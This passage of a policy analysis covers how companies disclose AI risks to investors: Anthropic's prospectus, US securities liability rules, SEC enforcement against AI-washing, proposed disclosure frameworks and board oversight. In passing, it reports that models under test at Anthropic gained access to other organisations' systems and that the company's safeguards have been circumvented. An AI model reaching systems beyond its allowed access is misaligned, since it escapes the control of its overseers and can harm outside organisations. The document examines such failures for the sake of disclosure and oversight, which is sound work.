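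Companies' disclosures also largely leave out harm to other people. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing presents AI's dangers only as possible costs to Anthropic. By Chakravorti's reading, it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti runs a public register of AI harms and wants Anthropic to publish a second document about them, so this is an advocate's view. Still, one would expect a filing written to the standard of financial materiality to focus on costs to the company.

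Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Mills calls it unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic plays the danger down, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. The wording partly supports this criticism. The central passage, as ABC News quotes it, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves open whether Anthropic itself shares the concerns. But the document can play the danger down and still be unusually candid, because few companies have told investors anything comparable.

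Anthropic raised $81.3 billion despite the warnings in its prospectus, and on 19 November its shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors may have ignored the risk factors, or they may have read them and judged the expected profits large enough to justify the risks.

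### Why general wording persists

Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for vague disclosure. Annual reports may lend themselves to hedged language. Companies may not yet manage AI risk well enough to have anything specific to report, or may only want to show regulators that they are aware of it. They may also fear that detail will bring lawsuits or upset investors.

The same data count somewhat against the first explanation. Among UK reports that described the company's own use of AI in 2025, 33.8 per cent were substantive, about three times the share for AI risk. Companies can evidently be specific about AI in an annual report when they want to be. Some of the difference arises because it is easier to name a product in use than to describe a failure that has not occurred, but legal incentives would also tend to produce it.

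#### Liability for statements and for silence

Under US law, a company is more likely to have to pay investors for a wrong statement than for a missing one. The leading case is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil, and an international shipping rule due to take effect in 2020 threatened demand for it. The company did not discuss the rule in its filings. In 2018 it announced that its storage business had shrunk, and the share price fell by about 41 per cent. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, arguing that the company should have disclosed the shipping rule as a known trend in its MD&A.

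The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", in which a company leaves out a fact without making any of its statements misleading. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the company left out. A company's breach of an SEC disclosure item does not by itself give investors a claim under that provision.

Specific statements about AI carry more legal risk than general ones. If a developer writes that its models "may produce harmful output", hardly any later event could prove the statement false. But a developer that says outside experts test every model before release may face a lawsuit as soon as it releases one untested. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague corporate optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Lawyers reviewing a draft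 therefore have good reason to remove its most informative statements.

Companies that leave out a risk can still face legal action. The SEC can enforce its disclosure items even where investors cannot sue, and the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about registration statements. Under section 11, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement omits a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Omitting a risk is therefore more legally dangerous for a company going public than for an established one filing an annual report, which probably explains some of the length of Anthropic's risk factors. Disclosure can also create legal risk. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

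#### The safe harbour for forecasts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. An investor who sues over such a statement will generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could cause a different outcome. Even without the label and warnings, the investor will generally lose unless they can prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false. The protection does not apply to enforcement by the SEC.

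The first condition encourages companies to list many risks, because a broad list is more likely to include the one that occurs. It does not require them to give probabilities. In principle, it should also discourage boilerplate, since courts have refused to treat generic warnings as meaningful. But a company that can rely on the second condition has less need for careful warnings.

The safe harbour also does not cover statements of present or past fact, and this limit matters more for AI safety. A retailer's prediction that an AI assistant will cut its support costs by 30 per cent next year can qualify, but its claim that the assistant already handles most calls without human help cannot. A developer's account of the tests it has run and the controls it has in place consists mostly of statements of present or past fact. The law therefore protects optimistic forecasts about AI but gives no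 special protection to descriptions of current safeguards, which are what readers of risk disclosure most lack.

The statute also excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use the safe harbour for forecasts in its prospectus. Courts have an older doctrine of their own, "bespeaks caution", under which sufficiently specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. A company going public therefore gains more from tailored warnings than from general ones. Now that Anthropic's shares are listed, forecasts in its regular reports can qualify for the statutory protection, and those reports will show whether its warnings become less specific.

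#### Trade secrets and security

Competitors and attackers can read a company's filings, just as shareholders can. A trade secret loses its legal protection when its owner publishes it, so a developer has good reason to keep its training methods and test designs out of a 10-K. A bank that explained exactly how its fraud model flags suspicious payments would help criminals avoid detection, and a developer that described the weak points of its misuse filters would likewise help attackers.

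These are good reasons to withhold techniques but weaker ones to withhold results. A company can report that a failed safety test delayed a product by two months without publishing the prompts that caused the failure. Anthropic's account of the stolen password shows how serious the incident was and gives an attacker little to use. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company left something out of a filing to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment, so a company can easily use secrecy as an excuse.

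### When the risk has already happened

Cautious wording can mislead investors. If a company warns that an event "could" happen when it knows the event already has, it gives investors the false impression that the event has not happened yet.

The federal appeals court for the western states applied this principle in *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021). In 2018 Google's staff discovered a software bug that had for years exposed private data from users of Google+, its social network. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and they decided not to disclose the bug. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told investors in its annual report that privacy failures could harm its reputation and business. Its next two quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed. In October 2018 the *Wall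 Street Journal* revealed the bug, and Alphabet's share price fell.

A lower court had dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived the main claims. It reasoned that warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. It did not matter that Google had fixed the bug by then. The judges were deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so they assumed the investors' allegations were true. No trial followed, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

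The law varies across the country, and some courts have been more willing to read risk factors as warnings about the future that imply nothing about the past. The Supreme Court took up a similar case against Facebook in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

An employer that knows its screening tool has rejected qualified applicants because of their age should not write only that such tools "may" produce biased results. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this problem in mind. According to ABC News, the company writes in its prospectus that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

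Few other companies write this way. When Jaworski and Sutton checked the passages their model had labelled as actual harm, they found only four reports, out of 9,821, that described a real incident caused by AI. The other companies were not necessarily hiding something, since many will have had no incident worth reporting, and the researchers suspect that companies record most incidents elsewhere. But although hundreds of reports a year mention AI risk, a reader has little chance of learning from them which risks have already caused harm.

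### AI-washing

So far regulators have acted mainly against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do or how much they use it, a practice called AI-washing. In 2024 the SEC settled with Delphia, an investment adviser that had advertised that its machine learning used clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity. The SEC found that Delphia had never used the data that way. At the same time, the SEC settled with a second adviser, Global Predictions, and the two firms agreed to pay $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

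The case of Presto Automation, which the SEC charged in January 2025, is closer to corporate reporting because Presto was a listed company making claims to its own shareholders. Presto sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and stated in filings and elsewhere that it removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to step in on the great majority of orders, and that Presto had failed to disclose that its early installations used another company's speech recognition. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

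Such cases remain rare. Bloomberg Government counts 23 AI-related actions that the SEC has brought in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all of them small, and most of the others concerned promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. The count excludes the Delphia and Presto cases because the SEC handled them in administrative proceedings. On this record, a large company with a vague AI risk factor has so far had little reason to expect a penalty.

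David Woodcock, the SEC's director of enforcement, said in a Reuters interview published on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. EconoTimes quotes his main concern as "that people are making accurate disclosures about material information" and notes that Reuters did not identify any company under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, which could extend enforcement from exaggerated claims about AI to concealment of its use.

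In June 2024, SEC staff said that when they review filings, they consider whether a company describes its own AI risks, explains its current or planned uses of AI, and has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. This guidance created no new obligations.

In principle the SEC could treat an inflated safety claim like an inflated product claim. A developer that falsely tells investors it tests every model rigorously has misled them much as Presto did. Such a case would be harder to prove, because investigators could count how many drive-through orders needed a human, but companies and their critics do not yet agree on how much testing is rigorous.

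## The proposed AI disclosure frameworks

The SEC can punish a company for a false statement about AI, but no rule lists the AI topics a company must cover. Four proposals would supply such a list. They come from a committee that advises the SEC, a research project, a non-profit and a group of researchers, and they differ a good deal in what companies would disclose and in whether disclosure would be mandatory.

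### The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee

Congress created the Investor Advisory Committee in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, to advise the SEC. On 4 December 2025 the committee adopted a recommendation on AI by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The SEC does not have to act on the recommendation.

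Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, quotes the discussion draft, which would have issuers do three things:

1. Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence".
2. Disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does.
3. Report separately on how they deploy AI and, if material, on its effects on internal operations and on consumer-facing matters.

A retailer that uses AI to schedule staff and to run a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions would describe both uses. If the scheduling system had cut wage costs materially, the retailer would report that under internal operations. If the chatbot's wrong answers had led to a material rise in refunds, it would report that under consumer-facing matters.

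In the draft, "if material" applies only to the effects. Read literally, the draft would require a company to define AI and describe its deployment even if AI hardly mattered to its business. The committee probably did not intend this. After the vote, the securities law blog freewritings.law described the recommendation as resting on a materiality standard, with attention to AI's impact on growth and financial results and to barriers to adoption.

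Reports differ on whether the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked for a rule or for guidance. Guidance explains companies' existing obligations and cannot create new ones. A rule binds companies, but the SEC must first propose it and take public comments. Digital Policy Alert's *Securities and Exchange Commission Investor Advisory Committee adopted recommendation regarding disclosure* (2025) describes a request for rules, while Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) describes a request for guidance. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses both words.

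The draft is unclear about whether the SEC should issue guidance or a rule. It recommends that the SEC "integrate AI disclosure guidance as part of existing disclosure items", and suggests that Regulation S-K may not need a separate part on AI because the items on business, lawsuits, cybersecurity and MD&A are flexible enough. But it also recommends that the SEC "require issuers to" make the three disclosures. Guidance is the better reading, since it fits the committee's reliance on existing items and matches the account on freewritings.law. However, guidance could not secure all three disclosures, because no existing item obliges a company to define AI. The SEC could encourage definitions through guidance but would need a rule to compel them.

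### The AI Disclosures Project

The AI Disclosures Project, based at the Social Science Research Council in New York, had published a more ambitious plan two months earlier. Strauss and colleagues modeled it on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule.

The proposal would begin with a guidance note, like the one on cybersecurity that SEC staff issued in 2011. The note would define material AI incidents in plain English and show companies what to write under each existing heading. It would also list warning signs that should prompt a company's lawyers to consider filing a Form 8-K. Some are numerical, such as an unusual change in a lender's rejection rate or in how often users bypass a model's restrictions. Others are decisions, such as loosening a model's safeguards or moving an important function to another company's model. No single sign would determine whether an event was material.

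The SEC would then add two disclosure items. The first is an 8-K item for reporting AI failures or changes that had a material effect on the business. The second is a standing section of the 10-K on how the company uses AI, who is responsible for it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which outside suppliers it depends on. An insurer whose claims software runs on one supplier's model would describe that dependence every year. If the supplier cut off access and claims processing stopped, the insurer might also have to file an 8-K.

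Companies would mark the main facts in the annual section with standard machine-readable tags, so that analysts could compare hundreds of companies without reading every report. Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to keep bringing cases over false claims about AI.

### Large private companies

These items would apply only to companies that report to the SEC. When Strauss and colleagues published their plan in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and so outside the reporting system, though securities fraud law still covered them.

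A private company can be required to report publicly if it has enough shareholders. In 2012 the JOBS Act, a law meant to make it easier for companies to raise money, increased the limit from 500 holders of record to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, investors with high incomes or substantial wealth). It also excluded employees who received their shares as pay from the count. Investors who pool their money in a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to hold one investment, count as a single holder.

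A hypothetical developer has 150 investment funds as direct shareholders, 12 SPVs that each pool 300 investors, and 1,800 employees who hold shares they received as pay. All the outside investors are accredited.

| Way of counting | Holders | Limit | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 162 | 2,000 | No |
| Employees included, as before 2012 | 1,962 | 500 | Yes |
| Current law, but counting the investors inside each SPV | 3,750 | 2,000 | Yes |

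Strauss and colleagues want to count the investors inside SPVs and narrow the exemption for employees. They would also cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime or 250 shareholders, and require companies that exceed the cap to register. Of these changes, the cap would affect the most frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than $50 billion of venture capital in 2025.

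They attribute the whole problem to the JOBS Act, but the practice of counting a pooled vehicle as one holder predates it. Restoring the limit of 500 would therefore not be enough for a company whose investors nearly all come in through SPVs. Changing the limit would require Congress to act, while the SEC already has the power to define how companies count their holders.

Strauss and colleagues argue that private AI developers already affect owners of listed shares. OpenAI's announcements of partnerships with Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD sharply raised those companies' share prices. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested heavily in private AI developers, so a Microsoft shareholder is exposed to OpenAI's risks without getting OpenAI's accounts.

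The US Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the SEC that the cost of reporting keeps some companies private, and that the country has roughly half as many public companies as in the 1990s. If reporting costs do deter listing, an AI item that applied only to reporting companies would give private developers another reason not to list. This is an argument against new items, but also for applying any new items to large private companies. The cost does not keep every company private, since Anthropic listed in November 2026 without any change to the thresholds.

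### Voluntary prompts and market pricing

Partnership on AI published its draft in July 2026 for companies to test. The draft is voluntary and is not a new reporting standard. It offers prompts for companies that already report under the IFRS, EU or Global Reporting Initiative standards, none of which has a topic of its own for AI. The prompts fall under four headings that are common in such standards:

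- **Governance:** who on the board is responsible for AI, and how AI results affect executives' performance reviews.
- **Strategy:** what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as hiring or law enforcement, and how contracts divide liability between the company, its suppliers and its customers.
- **Management of impacts, risks and opportunities:** which events would trigger the board's attention or public disclosure, and who audits the systems and how often.
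- **Metrics and targets:** measures of safety, AI incidents, audit results and effects on human rights.

Some of these prompts would produce much more useful answers than today's risk factors. An investor who learns that 18 per cent of a software company's revenue comes from hiring tools can estimate what a ban or a wave of discrimination claims would cost. The draft also covers harm to people outside the company, which Strauss and colleagues cover only where it affects the business. But a company can answer the easy questions about its committees and skip the one about audit results. Partnership on AI also accepts that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects do not suit measurement in numbers, so two companies' answers may not be comparable even if both answer in full.

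Moreira Tomei and colleagues want standardised disclosures about how companies develop and deploy AI so that markets can price the risk. They expect insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to put pressure on developers. An insurer could charge a developer with a poor safety record more, and a hospital could refuse to buy from it. Insurers and buyers can demand information before any regulator does, but they care mostly about losses they might bear themselves.

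### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Subjects | Legal force | Main audience | Safety testing | Containment | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor Advisory Committee | Definition of AI, board oversight, deployment and its material effects | Advice to the SEC, probably for guidance on existing items | Investors | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Disclosures Project | Incidents, use of AI, responsibility, controls, suppliers | None yet; binding if the SEC adopts the new items | Investors, analysts | Yes, as part of how a company tests and monitors its systems | Not named | Not named |
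| Partnership on AI | Governance, strategy, risk management, metrics, effects on people | Voluntary | Investors, civil-society groups, governments, academics | Yes, as safety metrics | Not named | Yes, including results |
| Moreira Tomei and colleagues | Development and deployment of AI systems | None; relies on market pressure | Investors, insurers, auditors, buyers | Fits under development | Fits under development | Yes, as one of four market mechanisms |

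Containment is the clearest gap. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that models under test had gained access to other organisations' systems, but none of the first three proposals has a prompt or item specifically about such an event. Under the AI Disclosures Project's plan, a company would report one on Form 8-K only if it had a material effect on the business. The gap probably exists because these proposals are for companies in general, most of which buy AI and have no experimental model to contain.

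### What counts as AI

Each proposal depends on a company knowing which of its systems are AI. The committee would let companies choose their own definitions. Strauss and colleagues define an AI incident, but neither they nor Partnership on AI defines AI.

Suppose two banks use identical software. Each has a credit-scoring model, a statistical formula fitted to records of past loans, that decides a million applications a year. Each also has a customer-service agent, built on a purchased language model, that answers questions and can refund fees of up to $50. The first bank defines AI as systems that generate text or images, while the second defines it as any system that learns from data.

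| Definition | Credit-scoring model | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| First bank's own | Not AI | AI |
| Second bank's own | AI | AI |
| Uniform, based on technique | Depends on where the line falls | AI |
| Uniform, based on function: any automated system that makes decisions about customers | Covered | Covered when it grants or refuses a refund, doubtful when it only answers questions |

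When companies choose their own definitions of AI, the second bank appears to rely more on AI than the first, although both use the same systems. The first bank also leaves out its credit model, which could do more damage than the agent. A faulty credit model can cause large loan losses or unlawful discrimination, while each of the agent's mistakes costs at most $50 in refunds. A careful reader could spot the difference by comparing the two definitions, but not by only counting mentions of AI.

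Even a definition chosen by the company, once published, would make it harder for the company to use "AI" broadly when promoting its products and narrowly when listing its risks. It would also give the SEC something to test claims against in cases of AI-washing.

A uniform definition would make companies easier to compare, but someone has to decide which systems count as AI. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A language model plainly qualifies. A credit-scoring formula is harder to classify, because it learned its weights from data but uses a statistical method decades older than the current AI boom. If the definition includes such formulas, companies may also have to list their sales forecasts and spam filters, but otherwise a bank could keep a scoring system out of its AI disclosures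 by choosing the older technique, even if the system rejected the same people as a newer one.

Even the terminology is unsettled. Alois (2026), in *SEC And AI*, reports that the SEC called its November 2026 roundtable on AI a discussion of "super intelligence", the term President Trump now uses for the technology. A search for "artificial intelligence" could miss a company that used this term instead.

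Strauss and colleagues partly avoid the problem by requiring incident reports based on the effect on the business, as in their example of a model failure that misprices loans. But the incident must still arise from the use of AI, so the first bank could say that its credit model was not AI and that it had nothing to report. A definition based on function would cover the credit model whatever technique it used, and seems the best of the four for reporting harm to customers. It would suit a frontier developer poorly, because the developer's most dangerous system may be a model that is still being tested and has no customers yet.

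### Whether anything new is needed

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, thinks the existing rules are enough. They are principles-based, so they cover material effects on a business whatever the cause. If AI changes a company's results, creates a serious risk or becomes central to its business model, the company can disclose this under the existing headings. Ervine quotes Atkins's warning against "prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing' that affects a business". Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, had made a similar argument against the cybersecurity rule. She said that disclosure tailored to each company would protect investors better and that the agency had shown little concern for the rule's cost to them.

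Some evidence supports this view. The share of US companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose steeply between 2020 and 2024 without any AI rule. John Gulliver, a member of the committee, also objected that the recommendation would add requirements just as the SEC was trying to reduce them.

The committee's main argument, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, was that a "lack of consistency" makes it hard for investors to find "clear and comparable information". Principles-based rules do little about this, because each company decides what is material and where to disclose it. One bank may describe its lending model in the business section, another may mention it only as a risk, and a third may leave it out. All three may be complying with the law, but an investor still can't tell which is the most exposed.

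The number of mentions also does little to support Atkins's position, since a company can mention AI without telling investors anything useful. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-Ks about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and had a language model rate the tone of those with enough text. It rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies use the form mainly to announce good news about AI, and the figures show this. But the figures are weak evidence that companies are hiding failures, because the 8-K is a natural place to announce a new contract and nobody knows how many material failures there were to report.

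The committee's proposal would also leave much of the inconsistency it criticizes, because every company would write its own definition of AI. The two banks are an example of this. A common definition, or at least a common minimum, would have fit the committee's argument better.

Schuman (2025), in *The devil of proposed SEC AI disclosure rule is in the details*, reports that some lawyers think the recommendation would not technically require companies to report anything they don't already have to. That is true of guidance and of facts that existing disclosure items cover, but a rule that went beyond those items would require companies to disclose facts they may now lawfully omit.

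Guidance seems a sensible middle course for companies that only use AI. Existing items already cover most of what matters to their investors, and examples from the SEC would make disclosures more consistent at little cost. The title of Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* suggests that some companies want guidance too. Guidance would achieve less for frontier developers, because no existing item calls for safety test results or containment failures. The SEC would need a rule to make developers report these routinely.

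### The SEC's position in late 2026

The SEC has taken up neither option. Its staff's 2024 statement is still the main official advice on AI, and the rules the agency proposed in 2026 are mostly meant to reduce disclosure. In February Atkins called for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, grounded in financial materiality, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

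The review of Regulation S-K that Atkins ordered in January could affect the committee's plan. The SEC took comments until 13 April, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining Item 106, the cybersecurity item. The committee considered Item 106 one of four existing items flexible enough to cover AI, and a shorter version might leave less room for AI.

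The proposals published so far would change other parts of the system:

- **Size and age of companies (May).** The proposal to exempt most companies from an auditor's report on internal controls would also lighten their disclosure requirements, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026).
- **Frequency (May).** Strauss and colleagues had argued that if quarterly reporting went, companies should give investors better event reports and annual reports in exchange. The SEC has proposed letting companies report half-yearly, but without an AI incident item in return.
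- **Climate (June).** The SEC would rescind its climate disclosure rules. In the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the agency reasons that the securities laws limit its power to add disclosure items and that its rules must elicit material information. On that reasoning, it is very unlikely to require companies to report AI's effects on society for their own sake.
- **Executive pay (November).** Companies would generally have to give detailed pay figures for two executives instead of five or more, according to the SEC's announcement. The two are the chief executive and the chief financial officer, so investors could lose sight of whether a highly paid head of AI has any financial incentive to put safety first.

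The November proposal would amend Regulation S-K, but the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists changes only to Items 201, 402, 403, 404, 601 and 1011, none of which the committee had chosen for AI disclosure.

The SEC is still interested in what companies tell investors about AI. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) places the enforcement director's October interview in the context of investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. This suggests the agency is more concerned with spending and revenue than with safety. The November roundtable covered how market participants use AI and machine-readable data, and the risks and costs involved, so it also had little to do with a developer's duty to report failures.

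The Investor Advisory Committee's agenda for 3 December 2026, as listed by Newsroom America, covered tokenised securities, bankruptcy and accounting oversight. For now, companies can choose whether to follow the committee's AI recommendation. According to the D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), the recommendation was unlikely to lead to rules or guidance but was a useful guide to best practice.

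## Governance disclosures

In a governance disclosure, a company states who decides how it builds or uses an AI system, who hears about the system's problems and who can stop it. The Investor Advisory Committee, the AI Disclosures Project and Partnership on AI all want companies to publish one. The committee argues that investors have an interest in "whether there are clear lines of authority", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. US companies put much of this information in the proxy statement.

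### Who is responsible

*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that boards usually assign AI oversight to an existing committee, most often the audit committee. Only 17 per cent of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee in 2026. *Call for More Corporate Disclosure on AI*, a Radical Compliance blog post, argues that audit committees are too busy with the accounts and internal controls to ever oversee AI properly. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) offers some support, finding that Fortune 100 companies describe AI oversight more fully, and more often write it into the committee's charter, when a committee other than audit is responsible. But boards that care more about AI may also be more willing to set up a technology committee, so the choice of committee may not cause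 the difference.

Directors' AI expertise is easier to count than to judge. Henderson and Smith report that 37 per cent of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2022, but for only 5 per cent of directors overall. On boards of about 11 people, that is one or two such directors at each of those companies. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports that some investors now find "technology" expertise too vague a description, since it could cover both a former software executive and someone who has tested language models. Some counts also include companies that are still looking for a director with AI expertise. Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025) summarises a 2025 review of 80 Fortune 100 companies with a headline figure of 44 per cent. That figure combined companies that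 had a director with AI expertise (35 per cent) and those that listed it as something they wanted on the board (15 per cent), with some doing both.

A committee that meets a few times a year can't run an AI system, so the disclosure should also name the executive who does and the person who can suspend it. OpenAI's published safety framework, for example, identifies who is responsible for releasing a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

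### Pay and suppliers

Partnership on AI suggests that companies explain whether executives lose pay when they break responsible-AI commitments. The important detail is how much they lose. Suppose the head of claims at a health insurer can earn a $500,000 bonus, with half tied to cutting costs and a tenth to accurate decisions. Letting accuracy collapse would cost the executive at most $50,000, while meeting the cost target would earn $250,000. The insurer could truthfully write that it links pay to responsible AI without telling investors that the incentives mostly favour speed and savings.

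Most companies buy their AI, so they also need to explain how they oversee the supplier. An insurer that licenses a claims model may not control when the supplier updates it, and an update can change which claims the model rejects. Investors would want to know who approves the purchase, whether the contract requires notice of updates, whether the insurer can test a new version before using it, and how it would process claims without the supplier.

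Partnership on AI also asks which risks a company can reduce itself, which depend on vendors, customers or governments, and how much leverage the company has over those parties. A small insurer may have to admit it has almost no leverage over a frontier developer and can only test the model's output. Crowell & Moring adds that the responsible committee may need to understand how far the company depends on major AI developers in the US, the EU or China, and to disclose how much a geopolitical disruption could affect the company.

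### Two versions of the same disclosure

Suppose the insurer uses its licensed model to approve or reject claims. A boilerplate disclosure might read:

> Our board recognises the importance of artificial intelligence and oversees its responsible use. Management regularly updates the board on AI matters, including emerging risks.

A more informative one, only a few sentences longer, might read:

> The board's technology committee oversees our automated claims system, which we license from a supplier. The chief medical officer reports to the committee in writing every quarter and can suspend the system without anyone else's approval. Clinicians recheck 200 rejected claims each week. If they find that more than 2 per cent were wrongly rejected, the chief medical officer must tell the committee's chair within 48 hours. This happened three times in 2026.

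Any company could publish a boilerplate governance disclosure. A specific one names a person with the power to stop the system, gives the frequency of reports and states the escalation threshold, the point at which managers must take a problem to someone more senior. These details reveal little that a competitor could use.

The size of the weekly sample matters as much as the 2 per cent threshold. Crossing it takes five wrong rejections in a sample of 200 claims, but only one in a sample of 20. The table shows how often each check would raise the alarm.

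| True share of rejections that are wrong | Alarm when checking 20 claims | Alarm when checking 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (half the threshold) | 18% of weeks | 5% of weeks |
| 4% (twice the threshold) | 56% of weeks | 90% of weeks |

The small sample raises more false alarms and still misses a serious problem in almost half of all weeks. With the larger sample, an investor can also interpret the three alarms in 2026. If the true error rate were a steady 1 per cent, chance alone would produce two or three alarms a year, so three are not a sign that the system is failing, though ten would be.

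Companies have to choose what measure decides whether managers report an AI problem to the board. If an insurer's managers report only AI problems that cost it more than $1 million, the board may never hear about wrongly rejected claims, because these save the insurer money in the short run. A frontier developer may do better to list events that managers must report, such as a model under test reaching another organisation's systems, than to use error rates.

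Real disclosures by large companies mostly fall between the two versions. In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, Wenger (2026) compares three proxy statements from 2025. Citigroup's technology committee "reviews trends that may affect the Company's strategy", including AI, and oversees management's policies on generative AI. Meta gives AI development and related risks to its privacy and product compliance committee. Lockheed Martin keeps primary oversight with the full board and divides particular subjects among three committees, one of which covers AI in classified programmes. Wenger calls Lockheed's disclosure exceptional, and it is the clearest of the three about who covers what. But none of the passages Wenger quotes includes a threshold or names anyone who can stop a system.

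### How many companies disclose board oversight

Estimates of the share of companies that disclose board oversight of AI range from 8 to 54 per cent, mainly because they cover companies of very different sizes. Two of the estimates come from ISS, a firm that advises investors on voting. *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* covers the earliest period, and *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers the most companies. Wenger gives Glass Lewis's figure, and Cybersecurity Dive reports EY's.

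| Source | Companies | Period | Share disclosing board oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | S&P 500 | September 2022 to September 2023 | About 15% |
| Cybersecurity Dive | Fortune 100 | 2024 | 16% |
| Cybersecurity Dive | Fortune 100 | 2025 | 48% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% |
| ISS | 3,048 companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 3000 | January 2026 | 8% |

The Investor Advisory Committee also cited a figure of 15 per cent for the S&P 500 in December 2025. The figure probably came from the older ISS study, which would make it two years out of date. That study also used a generous definition, counting any company that named a director with AI expertise. Disclosure has grown quickly since. Morrison (2025), in *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways*, reports EY's finding that the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee for AI more than tripled in one year.

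Smaller companies are much less likely to disclose board oversight of AI. If all 54 of the S&P 100 companies in Wenger's count are among the 245 that ISS found in 2026, only about 6 per cent of the remaining companies disclose it. ISS also found 481 companies with an AI-skilled director, nearly twice the number that describe any oversight, so many boards have an expert but don't tell investors who oversees AI.

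ISS concludes that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to govern it. That may be true, but the data cover only what companies publish. A company whose audit committee discusses AI every quarter but doesn't mention it in the proxy statement counts as having no oversight. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65 per cent of US investors said all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI.

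### Whether a committee proves anything

A committee can meet on schedule without asking useful questions. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, describes boards as still developing the skills, information flows and practices they need to govern AI. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39 per cent gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21 per cent a year earlier.

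A board can also exercise its formal powers and then have to reverse its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode does not show how the board would handle a dangerous model. Still, an accurate description of the board's legal powers would not have prepared an investor for the outcome.

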